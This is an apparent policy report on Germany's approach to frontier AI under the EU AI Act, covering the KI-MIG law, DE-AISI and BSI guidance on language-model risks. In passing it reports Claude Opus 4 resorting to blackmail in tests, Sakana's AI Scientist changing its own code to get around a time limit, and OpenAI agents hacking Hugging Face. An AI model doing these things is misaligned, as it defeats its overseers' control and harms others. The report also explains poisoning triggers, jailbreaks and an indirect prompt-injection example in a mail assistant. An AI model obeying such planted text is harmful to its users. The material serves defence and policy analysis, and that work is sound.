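Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 8 December after more than 36 hours of talks. The deal has two levels of rules, which the three governments had said they opposed.

All providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation and give the companies that build on their models the information they need. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

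| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Levels** | One, for all foundation models | One, for all foundation models | Two, the second for models with systemic risk |
| **Main duties** | Risk management, data checks, disclosure, list of copyrighted works | Model card and code of conduct | Documentation and copyright rules for all; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the second level |
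| **Penalties** | Fines | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the second level if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the threshold counts the total number of steps in training, not their speed. The abbreviation "FLOPS" often causes confusion because engineers also use it for operations per second, and the transcript of the December briefing wrongly expands it that way. A computing cluster that performs 10^18 operations per second would reach the threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster ten times faster would reach it in under 12 days, and the law would treat the two models alike.

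According to Hacker, Spain had first suggested 10^26, which would probably have missed every model then on the market. He preferred 10^24, to be sure of including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The final figure lies between the two. When Parliament was about to approve the Act in March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory thought that only GPT-4 met the final figure.

Bitkom was right that size is an imperfect measure of risk. A small, specialised model can be dangerous, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power. But a developer can calculate whether a model exceeds the threshold before anyone has tested it. The law also lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and it allows the Commission to place a model below the threshold in the second level or change the threshold itself.

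The threshold also made the Act's strictest duties unlikely to apply to Aleph Alpha, the German company that Berlin had wanted to protect. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes. The company's later Pharia model, with about seven billion parameters, would have needed roughly 240 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, far more than developers use for a model of that size.

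Observers disagreed about whether the German, French and Italian opposition to binding rules had succeeded. Hacker said it had apparently failed. Corporate Europe Observatory called it largely successful, because most of the obligations that Parliament had wanted for all models were gone. Hacker is closer to the truth on frontier models, since their developers became legally bound to test for dangers and reduce them. Corporate Europe Observatory has a point about ordinary models, since the remaining duties were mainly documentation, which is not so far from the model card.

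Aleph Alpha seemed content. In a statement of 12 December, it "moderately" welcomed the compromise but complained of vague legal terms and demanding requirements (Aleph Alpha, 2023). Andrulis later said that the Act was fine and that a lot of work had significantly improved it "on the finish line".

### How the coalition came to approve the text

The deal still needed the member states' approval, and Germany's was uncertain until the last week of January 2024. The economics ministry, led by Habeck of the Greens, and the justice ministry, led by the liberal FDP, shared responsibility for the Act. The digital minister, Wissing, also of the FDP, opposed the compromise. According to a Bundestag paper critical of the government, disputes over AI within the coalition had kept Wissing from influencing the negotiations and wasted valuable time.

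Germany usually abstains on an EU law when its governing coalition cannot agree. France and Germany were among the countries still pressing for looser rules on the most powerful systems in the weeks before the vote, to protect their national champions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. Wissing then gave way. On 30 January, the two lead ministries announced that Germany would vote yes (Table.Media, 2024).

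Bertuzzi (2024) writes in *EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law* that Wissing had become isolated among his coalition partners. Berlin's decision also left France without its most important ally. On 2 February, the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously, and Habeck's ministry welcomed the result, calling it the world's first comprehensive framework for AI (BMWK, 2024).

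Bloomberg (2024) quotes Wissing as saying that he had campaigned "until the very end" for rules more friendly to innovation, and that Germany would use all the freedom it had in applying the Act. Germany had considerable freedom over AI in German products, which national authorities supervise, but little over frontier models, because the Act gives their supervision to the AI Office in Brussels.

### The code of practice

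The AI Act states the duties of model providers in general terms, so the AI Office had a code of practice drawn up, which came out in 2025 and explains how providers can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply to all providers. The three governments had wanted codes to replace legal duties, whereas this one helps companies show that they are complying with them.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories must examine four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and test whether a model stays within it. These requirements are much closer to the concerns of the Bletchley summit than anything in the joint paper.

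The code was published in July 2025, shortly before the duties took effect on 2 August. It is a commitment by companies, so Germany had nothing to sign as a state. Aleph Alpha signed on 29 July. MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the other companies that had announced they would join, while Meta chose not to. In *A Signature and a Stance*, Aleph Alpha says that the AI Office had invited it to help draft the code, and that "progress does not come from resisting rules", a friendlier tone than Andrulis had taken in 2023.

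By then, Aleph Alpha had moved from training foundation models to selling AI software to companies and public authorities. Europe Alternatives' directory entry *Aleph Alpha* dates the change to September 2024, nine months after the deal in Brussels. Germany had argued for lighter rules partly to give a domestic developer the chance to catch up, but Aleph Alpha made this change before any of the rules for models applied.

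The drafting of the code led to new complaints about lobbying. Table.Media reported that LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman.

### Industrial AI and the digital omnibus

The EU next reopened the Act through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify its digital laws. Germany's digital ministry said in a speech at the Hanover industrial fair in April 2026 that it had been involved in the AI part of the package from the beginning (Bundesregierung, 2026).

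Merz opened the fair on 19 April by promising to free industrial AI from what he called a "regulatory straightjacket". GMA News' *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* reports that he wanted to exempt it from the Act's restrictions where possible and give it more freedom than consumer AI. Heise online quotes his complaint that Brussels had planned the rules many years ago without anticipating how widely industry would use AI.

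The demand concerned machines, such as a car-factory robot that uses a camera and an AI system to stop when a worker comes too close. EU law on machinery already required the manufacturer to prove that the robot was safe, and the AI Act would have added a second set of requirements for the AI system. The electrical industry's association, ZVEI, had long complained of such double regulation. The machinery builders' association, VDMA, said that Merz's call came "at exactly the right time", according to PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*.

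The other member states were not persuaded at first. Four days after the speech, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the Council had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI, putting it in conflict with Parliament. The two sides still reached a provisional agreement on 7 May that gave German industry much of what it wanted. Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) reports that, under the deal, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery and the Commission is to write safety requirements for AI into the machinery rules. Manufacturers still have to assess the risks, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to follow the current state of science and technology until new standards are available.

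None of this eased the rules for developers of frontier models. Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026), published on 31 July, names later deadlines for high-risk AI and the end of duplicate testing for machinery as the main benefits for companies. It also notes that breaches of the existing duties for general-purpose models would become punishable on 2 August.

A separate part of the omnibus, on data, matters more to model developers. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus* that the member states agreed on 21 October to a position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. This would affect people's privacy, but it would not change the duty to test models for dangerous abilities.

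The digital ministry was more cautious about frontier models in 2026 than the government had been three years earlier. Its September statement accepted that models escaping their tests would require new policy. The government's October 2023 list of AI risks had not included that danger.

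## What does Berlin leave to the EU, and what remains its own task?

Germany leaves the rules for general-purpose AI models, and their enforcement, to the EU. German authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with these models, and the country remains responsible for its own security. The government described its position on models in July 2025, when members of parliament asked what it would do about AI that resists human control. Germany had not yet named an authority for AI products, and the law that did so, the KI-MIG, took effect a year later.

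### What the government told parliament in July 2025

The German federal government answered 30 written questions from the AfD in Bundestag paper 21/968 (Bundesregierung, 2025). The AfD members took two press reports as their starting point. One was about tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. The other described an experiment in which AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, changed its own source code to get around a time limit and then restarted itself.

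The members concluded that AI had reached a new level of autonomy. They asked how the government would keep models already in use from becoming uncontrollable, whether it would ban AI models from making unauthorised changes to code, and whether it was considering a moratorium on AI that might modify itself.

The government had no further information about the Claude tests. It answered the questions on uncontrollable models, self-modifying code and a moratorium together, mostly by describing the AI Act. It said that the EU regulated models, the AI Office supervised them, and Germany planned no rules of its own alongside this comprehensive regulation. That amounts to rejecting both the ban and the moratorium, but the government gave no reason why either would be a bad idea in itself. It also did not say whether the reported behaviour worried it.

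The members also asked about a central body to monitor self-modifying systems, a special licence for highly autonomous ones and a duty to report them. The government pointed to the future KI-MIG, which the ministries were still negotiating. The members also asked whether independent ethics commissions would analyse the risks of new models before approval. The government replied that AI models need no approval under EU law. Developers only have to give notice of models with systemic risk, and the code of practice provides for outside evaluations.

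One of the government's answers did not address the question. The members had asked about compulsory "sandboxing", which in computing means running an experimental system in isolation so that it cannot affect anything outside. The government replied that the AI Act provides for *Reallabore*, or regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under an authority's supervision. These help start-ups that are unsure of the rules, but they do not keep an AI system from getting out. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face a year later had got past technical limits of the kind the AfD had in mind.

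AfD members were also mistaken when they wrote that systems which change their own code would typically count as high-risk under the AI Act, or even as prohibited. The Act classes systems mainly by what people use them for, so a self-modifying program that sorts holiday photos would fall into neither category. When the members asked how the government assessed such systems, it referred them to its answer about the KI-MIG.

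The government did see cybersecurity as partly a national task. It said the BSI needed new powers to monitor the security of AI systems effectively, and that it was considering changing the law that governs the agency. It relied on tougher laws, specialised investigators and international cooperation to combat criminals who use AI.

The government also reported spending about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects on safe and ethically responsible AI, a drop of about 16 percent. Another €50 million a year went to five university AI centres that do such research among other things, but the government did not say how much of it went to that research. The AfD had also asked what the 2025 and 2026 budgets would provide for preventing dangerous autonomous behaviour, and the government replied that the budgets were not finished. The project money for 2024 was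 about a tenth of UK AISI's annual budget. The comparison is imperfect because the German money covers ethics as well as safety and supports scattered projects, but it gives an idea of how small the field was in Germany.

### What the other parties asked about

Parliamentary questions from other parties in the following year covered different subjects. The Left asked about the ministries' use of AI, and the Bundesregierung (2025) replied in November. The Greens asked about AI in research and science, and the Bundesregierung (2025) replied in December. In the spring, the Greens asked about the new digital ministry's structure and priorities, the subject of the Bundesregierung's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Left returned to the ministries' use of generative AI after the weekly *Die Zeit* reported that at least one of Karsten Wildberger's speeches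 was entirely AI-generated, and the Bundesregierung (2026) replied in July.

None of these four was about loss of control over frontier models. An AfD member had also asked about safety institutes after Bletchley, and the government had explained its preference for regulating uses of AI in reply to the AfD in October 2023. The party therefore prompted several of the most informative official statements on frontier AI.

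The AfD was not consistent. In July 2025, its members wanted Germany to set up market surveillance faster and give the authorities enough staff and equipment. In June 2026, the party called the KI-MIG bureaucratic bloat. According to the Bundestag, it also voted in committee with the governing parties to reject a Green motion for enough posts at BNetzA.

osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk* reports that Johannes Schätzl, a digital policy expert of the governing Social Democrats, called for a stronger BSI and stronger research institutions that could independently analyse what the strongest AI models can do.

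### Models for the AI Office, products for BNetzA

The division of work depends on the distinction between AI models and AI systems, because different authorities deal with each. Claude Opus 4 is a model. If a company builds it into software that ranks job applicants, that software is an AI system.

Article 88 of the AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office does this work. Article 89 lets the office monitor whether developers comply, and gives companies that build on a model the right to complain about its developer. Under the articles that follow, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

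In its July 2025 answer, the German government noted that the Commission's decision establishing the AI Office also requires the office to watch for unforeseen risks from general-purpose models and report them to the member states. Berlin was relying on the office to find out about dangers as well as to regulate them.

The first paragraph of the German law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), limits it to AI systems. The Bundestag digital committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) lists the parts of the AI Act that German authorities enforce: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, transparency, and monitoring after a product's release. The list does not include the chapter on general-purpose models.

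The Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA) is responsible unless the KI-MIG names another authority. The agency says its remit includes AI in radio equipment and in certain sensitive uses, such as managing workers, education and critical infrastructure. Its inspectors can demand documents, enter business premises during working hours and examine a system remotely through a programming interface. Under the KI-MIG, a company that withholds required information or access faces a fine of up to €50,000. The EU's AI Act sets much higher fines for more serious breaches.

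The BSI got a smaller role than the government's answer had suggested. Until Germany names an authority under a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products, the BSI reports suspected security flaws in high-risk AI systems to the authority in charge, often BNetzA, which decides whether to act. The BSI and BNetzA also draw up joint standards for testing the security of such systems.

BNetzA is also Germany's contact point for the AI Office and passes its enquiries on to the right authority. According to Pralle and colleagues, BNetzA may in turn ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where this is necessary and proportionate to help BNetzA supervise the market. If BNetzA were investigating the recruitment software, and its German maker blamed the American model but had no documents for it, BNetzA could ask the Commission to step in. Developers may therefore be wary of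 DE-AISI, in which BNetzA takes part, for fear that information they share voluntarily will end up in such a request.

### How the KI-MIG came about and what it costs

In February 2026, Chancellor Merz sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states. In a covering letter, printed with the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), he called it especially urgent. Germany had missed the August 2025 deadline and risked infringement proceedings, which the EU brings against member states that break its law.

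Wildberger presented the bill to the Bundestag on 20 March. In the speech, published by the federal government, he described a Munich founder whose AI makes production up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was an American company because the legal framework in the US was faster and easier to put into practice. He promised a law without expensive extras and "deliberately" no new "AI super-authority" with a huge overhead. Existing agencies would do the work, so companies would keep the contacts they knew. He told those who wanted more centralisation that the constitution limited it.

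Wildberger told the members that AI is no ordinary tool, because it reasons, plans and acts. He then addressed worries about jobs and about children who leave their thinking to chatbots, but he did not mention cyberattacks or loss of control. He called *Sicherheit* "our moat", meaning that trustworthy products would give Germany a competitive advantage in fields such as health care and public administration. The speech was about selling AI safely, which is also roughly the subject of the KI-MIG.

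The committee recommended the bill on 10 June with the votes of the CDU/CSU and SPD. The AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The Greens thought the supervision too weak and short of resources. Their 21 demands dealt mostly with staffing, data protection, facial recognition and the independence of the authorities. One demand, that the state analyse complaints for early signs of systemic risks, came close to frontier AI. The Left doubted the independence of the new chamber for AI used by the police, border authorities and courts, because BNetzA's president chairs it.

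The committee also considered a citizen's petition for a permanent authority to approve and control AI technologies that affect copyright, jobs, security and social life. It judged the request partly met. The new law named authorities but did not introduce approval for models.

The Bundestag passed the act, which covers the supervision of AI products, on 11 June (Bundestag, 2026, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). Three days earlier, the National Security Council had separately decided to create DE-AISI, an institute for frontier models. *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that an attempt to send the act to a mediation committee of the two chambers failed and the Bundesrat approved it. The act took effect on 29 July, nearly a year after the EU deadline.

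The Bundestag budget committee's report, *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), puts the total cost to public administration at about €49.4 million a year, plus a one-off €8.1 million. BNetzA needs 45 posts, 35.2 for specialist tasks and 9.8 for support, and the BSI needs 13. Another eight go to the federal office that develops technology for the security agencies, and five to the institute for occupational safety.

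Two-thirds of the annual cost, about €33 million, falls on the states and municipalities. The AfD complained that the federal government refused to compensate the states for it. None of this money pays for supervising frontier models, because the act does not cover those models. The 45 posts at BNetzA are for the recruitment software, the complaints desk and the regulatory sandbox.

### If a new model can carry out cyberattacks

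Suppose an American company releases a model throughout the EU, and German researchers find that it can break into hospitals' software with little human help.

The AI Office can order the developer to hand over its test results, and it can evaluate the model itself. BNetzA has no such power over the model. The BSI can examine IT products on the market under its own law, so it could study the model much as an outside user would, but it would not see the developer's internal tests. Under the AI Act, only the Commission can make the developer add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

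If a German company had built the model into a product that BNetzA supervises, such as software that controls a waterworks, BNetzA could demand the software's documentation and restrict its sale. The digital omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so this option will matter more in later years. It would not help much against the danger in the example, because a criminal who attacks a hospital can use the model directly, without a certified product.

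For the same reason, BNetzA might find it hard to make a formal request to the Commission. Its right to do so exists to support its own market supervision, and a general fear of attacks on hospitals does not easily fall within that task. The government could still alert the AI Office informally, but the decision would be made in Brussels.

German authorities can act alone to protect the likely victims. The BSI can warn hospitals and tell them which flaws to repair first, and the police can pursue the attackers. DE-AISI can test the model and advise the government, but it has no regulatory powers and depends on the developer for any access beyond what the public has.

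Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reports that German banks discussed the model's risks with officials, including the central bank and the financial regulator BaFin. BaFin told financial firms to prepare to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities quickly. The advice was sensible, and it addressed only the firms because BaFin had no authority over Anthropic's model.

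The EU's powers were also incomplete at that point. The Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026, and Germany's BNetzA gained its powers under the AI Act only four days earlier. Mythos, which Anthropic had not made generally available, also raised the question of how far the new powers cover unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so the AI Office's authority is less certain over a model that its developer keeps in-house, however dangerous it may be.

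### Should Germany leave models to the EU?

The first argument for leaving the rules to the EU is the single market. A developer normally offers the same model in all 27 member states. If Germany demanded an extra test before release, the company could run it for Germany alone or keep the model out of the country. If every government demanded a different test, small developers would suffer most. Germany faces a similar problem at home, because the 16 states supervise AI in their own public bodies. Bitkom (2026) calls for BNetzA to have binding means of coordination to keep supervision consistent. The centre that the KI-MIG created at BNetzA can offer the other authorities training and general advice on checking AI systems, but the advice is not binding.

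There are also few people who can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and AI companies pay them well. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report that puts the rise in pay for AI safety and alignment specialists since 2023 at 45 percent. It would make little sense for 27 governments to compete for these people so that each could check the same documents from the same few developers.

EU law leaves Germany little room for national rules. The AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU market, so a German law imposing additional duties on model developers would probably conflict with it. In its answer of July 2025, the government said that it planned no national rules, but it did not say that EU law forbids them.

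This is a persuasive case against German rules for models, but it is not a reason for Germany to go without its own knowledge of them. The AI Act leaves member states free to fund research, test a model with the developer's consent and prepare their hospitals for what the model can do.

Pralle and colleagues argue for a national role because member states are responsible for their own security. They also point to the definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market and harm that can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products built on it. The definition does not include a particular country's exposure. If a model were unusually good at attacking a control system found mainly in German factories, the AI Office might reasonably give it less attention than Berlin would.

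The point about the definition is correct, but it probably matters less for cyberattacks than it seems. A model that can break into German hospitals can usually break into French ones too, so the AI Office would have strong reason to act. National security is the better argument. To judge a threat to its power grid, Germany has to combine knowledge of the model's capabilities, the grid's weaknesses and hostile states. Much of that information is secret, and a government will not readily share it with an EU office that supervises companies.

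Germany also needs to know enough to use the help it gets from Brussels. In July 2025, the government could say nothing about the Claude tests beyond what had been in the press. It was too early to judge the AI Office by this, because the duties for model developers took effect only the following month. But in its June 2026 paper on an institute, Bitkom wrote that the government still lacked a detailed enough picture of what frontier models can do and what effects they have. Bitkom had reason to stress this gap because it was campaigning for the institute, though Schätzl's appeal for independent analysis suggests that people inside the coalition saw it too.

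In its 2025 answer, the German government treated regulating frontier models and understanding them as a single task and assigned it to the EU's AI Office. It later separated the two with DE-AISI, an institute that is to build Germany's own understanding of these models. The power to make a developer change or withdraw a model remains with the EU.

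## What has the Federal Office for Information Security said about language-model risks?

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published advice on large language models since May 2023, mostly for companies and public authorities that want to use them safely. In early 2025 it saw no evidence that these models had noticeably increased the amount of malware. By November 2026 it considered AI one of the main reasons IT security in Germany had worsened. BSI's guides cover software and data in detail but do not treat loss of control or biological and chemical weapons as separate risks. None of its main publications reports a test of a frontier model like those UK AISI carries out.

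### The publications since 2023

BSI worked on AI before chatbots became popular. In 2019 it set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence to develop criteria, methods and tools for auditing AI systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview on its website. It studied, for example, whether software in self-driving cars still recognises dirty or damaged traffic signs. A BSI team also used AI to win a contest at a cryptography conference in 2020.

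The agency asks three questions about AI: how to protect AI systems from attack, how AI can improve IT security, and what new threats arise when attackers use AI. All three concern IT security, which explains much of what the agency's later guides include and omit.

Its main publications on language models are:

- **3 May 2023:** BSI publishes the first edition of its guide for industry and public authorities, *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (2023), or "Large AI Language Models". The English version is dated 15 May.
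- **4 April 2024:** BSI staff members Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) revise the guide as version 1.1, under the title *Generative AI Models*.
- **2024:** BSI assesses what AI does for attackers and defenders in *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?*
- **2024:** BSI and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, publish joint recommendations on AI coding assistants, which help programmers write software.
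- **January 2025:** BSI completes version 2.0 of the guide on 17 January. The web page for it, BSI's *Generative AI Models* (2025), is dated 21 January.
- **August 2025:** BSI and ANSSI publish *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*. "LLM" stands for large language model.
- **Later in 2025:** BSI issues guidance on evasion attacks, in which someone manipulates a model through its input.
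- **19 November 2026:** BSI presents its annual report on IT security, which gives AI a much larger role than before.

The 2024 edition of the guide covered only text, despite its new title. Version 2.0 added image and video generators, and BSI plans to look at audio. Both editions list 28 risks, though BSI merged and rearranged some for version 2.0.

The BSI used a language model to translate the guide into English and explained how it had followed its own advice. Confidentiality was not a concern because the text was public. Staff proofread the translation in case it contained made-up content. The BSI wants every company or authority to do a similar risk analysis, usually a longer one, before introducing generative AI.

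### Risks in ordinary use

The 2025 edition sorts the risks by origin. Alt and colleagues list nine that can arise without anyone intending harm, seven that come from misuse and 12 that come from attacks on the model.

The best-known risk in ordinary use is hallucination, when a model invents something, such as a scientific article, and presents it convincingly. Users may believe it because the language is fluent, a tendency that BSI calls automation bias. Another risk is that the company operating the model may read what users type in, or use it for training. The same applies to a user's e-mails if an assistant manages them.

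BSI also warns that organisations can become dependent on a model's developer or operator. Most organisations cannot afford to train and run a large model themselves, so they rent access to one over the internet. They then have little influence over whether it stays available or which safeguards it has. BSI adds that operators often give them too little information to judge the risks.

The main countermeasure BSI recommends is for organisations to choose carefully, by drawing up criteria for the model and its operator. It suggests about 20 questions for this, including what data the model was trained on, how the developer tested it, what risks remain and whether the organisation could run it on its own computers. The quality of the answers depends on what the developer is willing to disclose.

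An organisation can make hallucination less likely by using retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a collection of documents, such as a public authority's laws and guidelines, and passes the relevant passages to the model along with the question. However, an attacker who plants a false document in the collection can influence the answers. BSI points out that other countermeasures can also create new risks.

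The guide also recommends methods that explain a model's output. One method removes or changes a word in the input and checks how the answer changes, to show how much that word mattered. However, BSI notes that experts dispute the validity of some of these methods. Its 2025 white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, describes their limits when assessors rely on them to judge an AI product.

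Code is a special case because a mistake in it can remain unnoticed for years. A coding assistant may produce programs with security flaws or use outdated libraries, which are ready-made software that programmers build into their own. It may also recommend a library that does not exist. If a criminal has published malware under the invented name, a programmer who trusts the recommendation will install it. BSI and ANSSI's joint paper on coding assistants covers these problems, ways to reduce the risks, and the technology's benefits.

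### Misuse and attacks on the model

In cases of misuse, the model works as its developer intended but the user has bad intentions. Criminals can have it write phishing e-mails in flawless German, or imitate a managing director's style to persuade an employee to transfer money. Someone could also use a model to identify people in anonymised court decisions by combining the remaining details with news articles. The office also lists fake product reviews, propaganda, malware and research for crimes.

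BSI's advice on misuse includes using tools to detect AI-generated content. Some look for statistical patterns in a text, and others look for a watermark, a hidden signal that the developer has the model add to its output. A criminal can avoid the watermark by choosing a model without one. A company can generally do little to protect itself against misuse of other companies' models beyond training its staff and filtering its email.

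Attacks are different because the model itself is the target. BSI concentrates on three types:

- **Poisoning attacks** manipulate a model through its training data, its stored parameters or the programs around it. A poisoned model may behave normally until a particular word appears in the input.
- **Privacy attacks** extract information, such as confidential training data or other people's conversations with a chatbot. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct a text that appeared only once in the training data.
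- **Evasion attacks** change the input so that the model ignores its safeguards or makes a mistake. They include jailbreaks, in which users talk a model into giving answers that its developer wanted to prevent.

Many of the countermeasures are familiar from other areas of IT security. Organisations should control access, keep the training environment separate from their other systems, and use cryptographic signatures so that nobody can replace a file unnoticed. They can also filter a model's inputs and outputs.

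None of these measures is certain to detect a model that someone has already poisoned. The BSI calls testing for hidden behaviour a significant challenge, because the behaviour may appear only at a certain time or in a certain setting. Institutes that test frontier models have a similar problem.

### Indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the text that a language model receives as input. In a prompt injection, someone words the prompt so that the model departs from the role its developer gave it. The injection is indirect when a third party supplies the manipulating text, for example through a website or a document, without the user's knowledge.

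An assistant might read a user's incoming mail and write a summary every morning. A travel agency could send a newsletter containing a line, perhaps invisible to human readers, that asks AI assistants to put the message first and call it urgent. When the user asks for the summary, the software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the new e-mails into one long text and passes it to the model. If the model follows the agency's line, an advertisement for beach holidays appears above a message from the user's boss. This can happen without the agency breaking into the mailbox or the user making a mistake.

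This can happen because, as Alt and colleagues write, language models do not distinguish between instructions and other text. A model that is supposed to summarise a web page may mistake an ordinary sentence on it for a command, even if nobody is trying to manipulate the model. The 2024 edition listed this weakness as a separate risk, and BSI had already published on indirect prompt injection in 2023.

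An attack on an assistant that can act for its user could do real damage. BSI mentions unwanted purchases, deleted messages, and an e-mail sent from the victim's own account that reveals earlier conversations. The victim may find it hard to discover the cause, because a language model's explanations of its own output are unreliable.

### How to limit the damage, and why some risk remains

In their joint paper, BSI and the French agency ANSSI apply the principle of zero trust to language models. Under this principle, a system checks each access request rather than trusting a user, device or program merely because it is already inside the network. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), ANSSI's page on the paper, lists three of the recommendations: limiting the system's access rights, making its decision-making transparent, and having people supervise critical decisions.

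For the mail assistant, this could mean the following:

1. It can read new messages but has no access to the archive, the address book or the company's files.
2. It can draft replies but cannot send or delete anything.
3. It shows which messages each part of the summary comes from, so that the user can trace an odd item.
4. If it later gets permission to do more, the user has to confirm any step that is hard to reverse.

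The newsletter might still appear at the top of the summary, but the assistant could not forward the user's correspondence even if the hidden line contained an instruction to do so. These principles work even when the model follows the hidden instruction, which makes them more dependable than a measure that relies on detecting it first.

BSI's 2025 guidance on evasion attacks adds measures of the second type. It is for developers and IT managers in organisations that have decided to run an existing model such as OpenAI's GPT. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* lists secure prompts, filtering, zero trust and monitoring for anomalies among the guidance's recommendations. ayedo's *BSI*, a company blog post on the guidance, describes four levels of measures. At the first level, filters check the model's input and output, and the software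 marks outside content so that the model can more easily distinguish it from instructions.

BSI says these measures make attacks harder and reduce the possible harm, but it does not expect them to make a system immune. The guide to generative AI similarly warns that some risk may remain even if an organisation implements every countermeasure, partly because of the nature of the models, and that removing this risk could make the models less useful.

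Conventional software can keep commands and data strictly apart, so that a customer's name in a database never becomes a command, but a language model has no such boundary. A mail assistant is useful because it understands free text, including requests such as "please reply by Friday", so a filter that removed every request from incoming mail would make its summaries worthless. A filter that lets ordinary requests through will sometimes let through a manipulative one. Marking outside content makes the model more likely to ignore instructions in it, but cannot guarantee that it will.

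Human supervision also has limits, because people who have to confirm 50 harmless steps a day may approve the next one without reading it. This is a form of the automation bias that BSI warns about elsewhere. Giving the assistant fewer permissions is often safest, but many companies will not want to do so because they are buying it to save work.

### How BSI's view of the threat changed

*How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?*, BSI's 2024 assessment, found that AI was lowering the barriers to malicious activity and helping attackers write and alter malware, deceive people and analyse data. BSI thought defenders could also become more productive but would have to respond faster and on a larger scale.

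The guide to generative AI was more reassuring about malware. Its April 2024 and January 2025 editions both state, in identical wording, that there was no evidence that language models had caused a noticeable increase in malware. BSI argued that antivirus programs would often recognise AI-generated code because it resembled older malware. It also thought a successful attack took broad and current expertise, which generative AI could hardly replace.

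BSI admitted in the same passage that it is very difficult to prove afterwards that a language model helped write a program. That weakens its conclusion, since an increase caused by AI would have been hard to trace to AI. The argument about expertise was stronger, but it depended on what models could do at the time.

In November 2025, BSI still called the situation "tense". The Bundesregierung's *Lagebericht 2025 des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2025) states that that year's report was presented on 11 November and covers the 12 months to the end of June. In slides summarizing the findings, Pasbrig, a BSI official, wrote that AI was making the threat more dynamic, and listed AI-assisted attacks under the outlook, next to future attacks on encryption with quantum computers.

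BSI's tone changed in 2026. In April, it said it expected Claude Mythos to have significant consequences for cybersecurity and that it was in contact with Anthropic (*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*, 2026). In August, after the OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, BSI and the domestic intelligence service warned of growing dangers from powerful AI, though they also saw opportunities (n-tv, *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme*, 2026). They were concerned about models that find vulnerabilities and automate attacks (dpa, *Behörden warnen vor mehr KI-gestützten Cyberangriffen*).

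In October, BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, publicly accused the leading AI companies of being lax about cybersecurity (dpa-AFX, *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*, 2026). Before that, BSI had used its guides mostly to tell users how to cope with the weaknesses of AI products.

The annual report followed on 19 November. BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026 and rates the situation as "tense to critical". BSI gives two reasons for the change: developments in AI, and attacks that exploit weaknesses in software. BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) contains these figures:

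| Measure | Change from the previous period |
|---|---|
| BSI Cyber Index, a new overall measure | up 50% |
| Vulnerable attack surfaces, meaning systems that attackers could exploit | up 117% |
| New vulnerabilities and weaknesses | up 35% |
| Scans by attackers looking for vulnerable systems | up 57% |
| Attacks that exploit vulnerabilities | up 48% |
| New malware variants sent by e-mail | down 20% |

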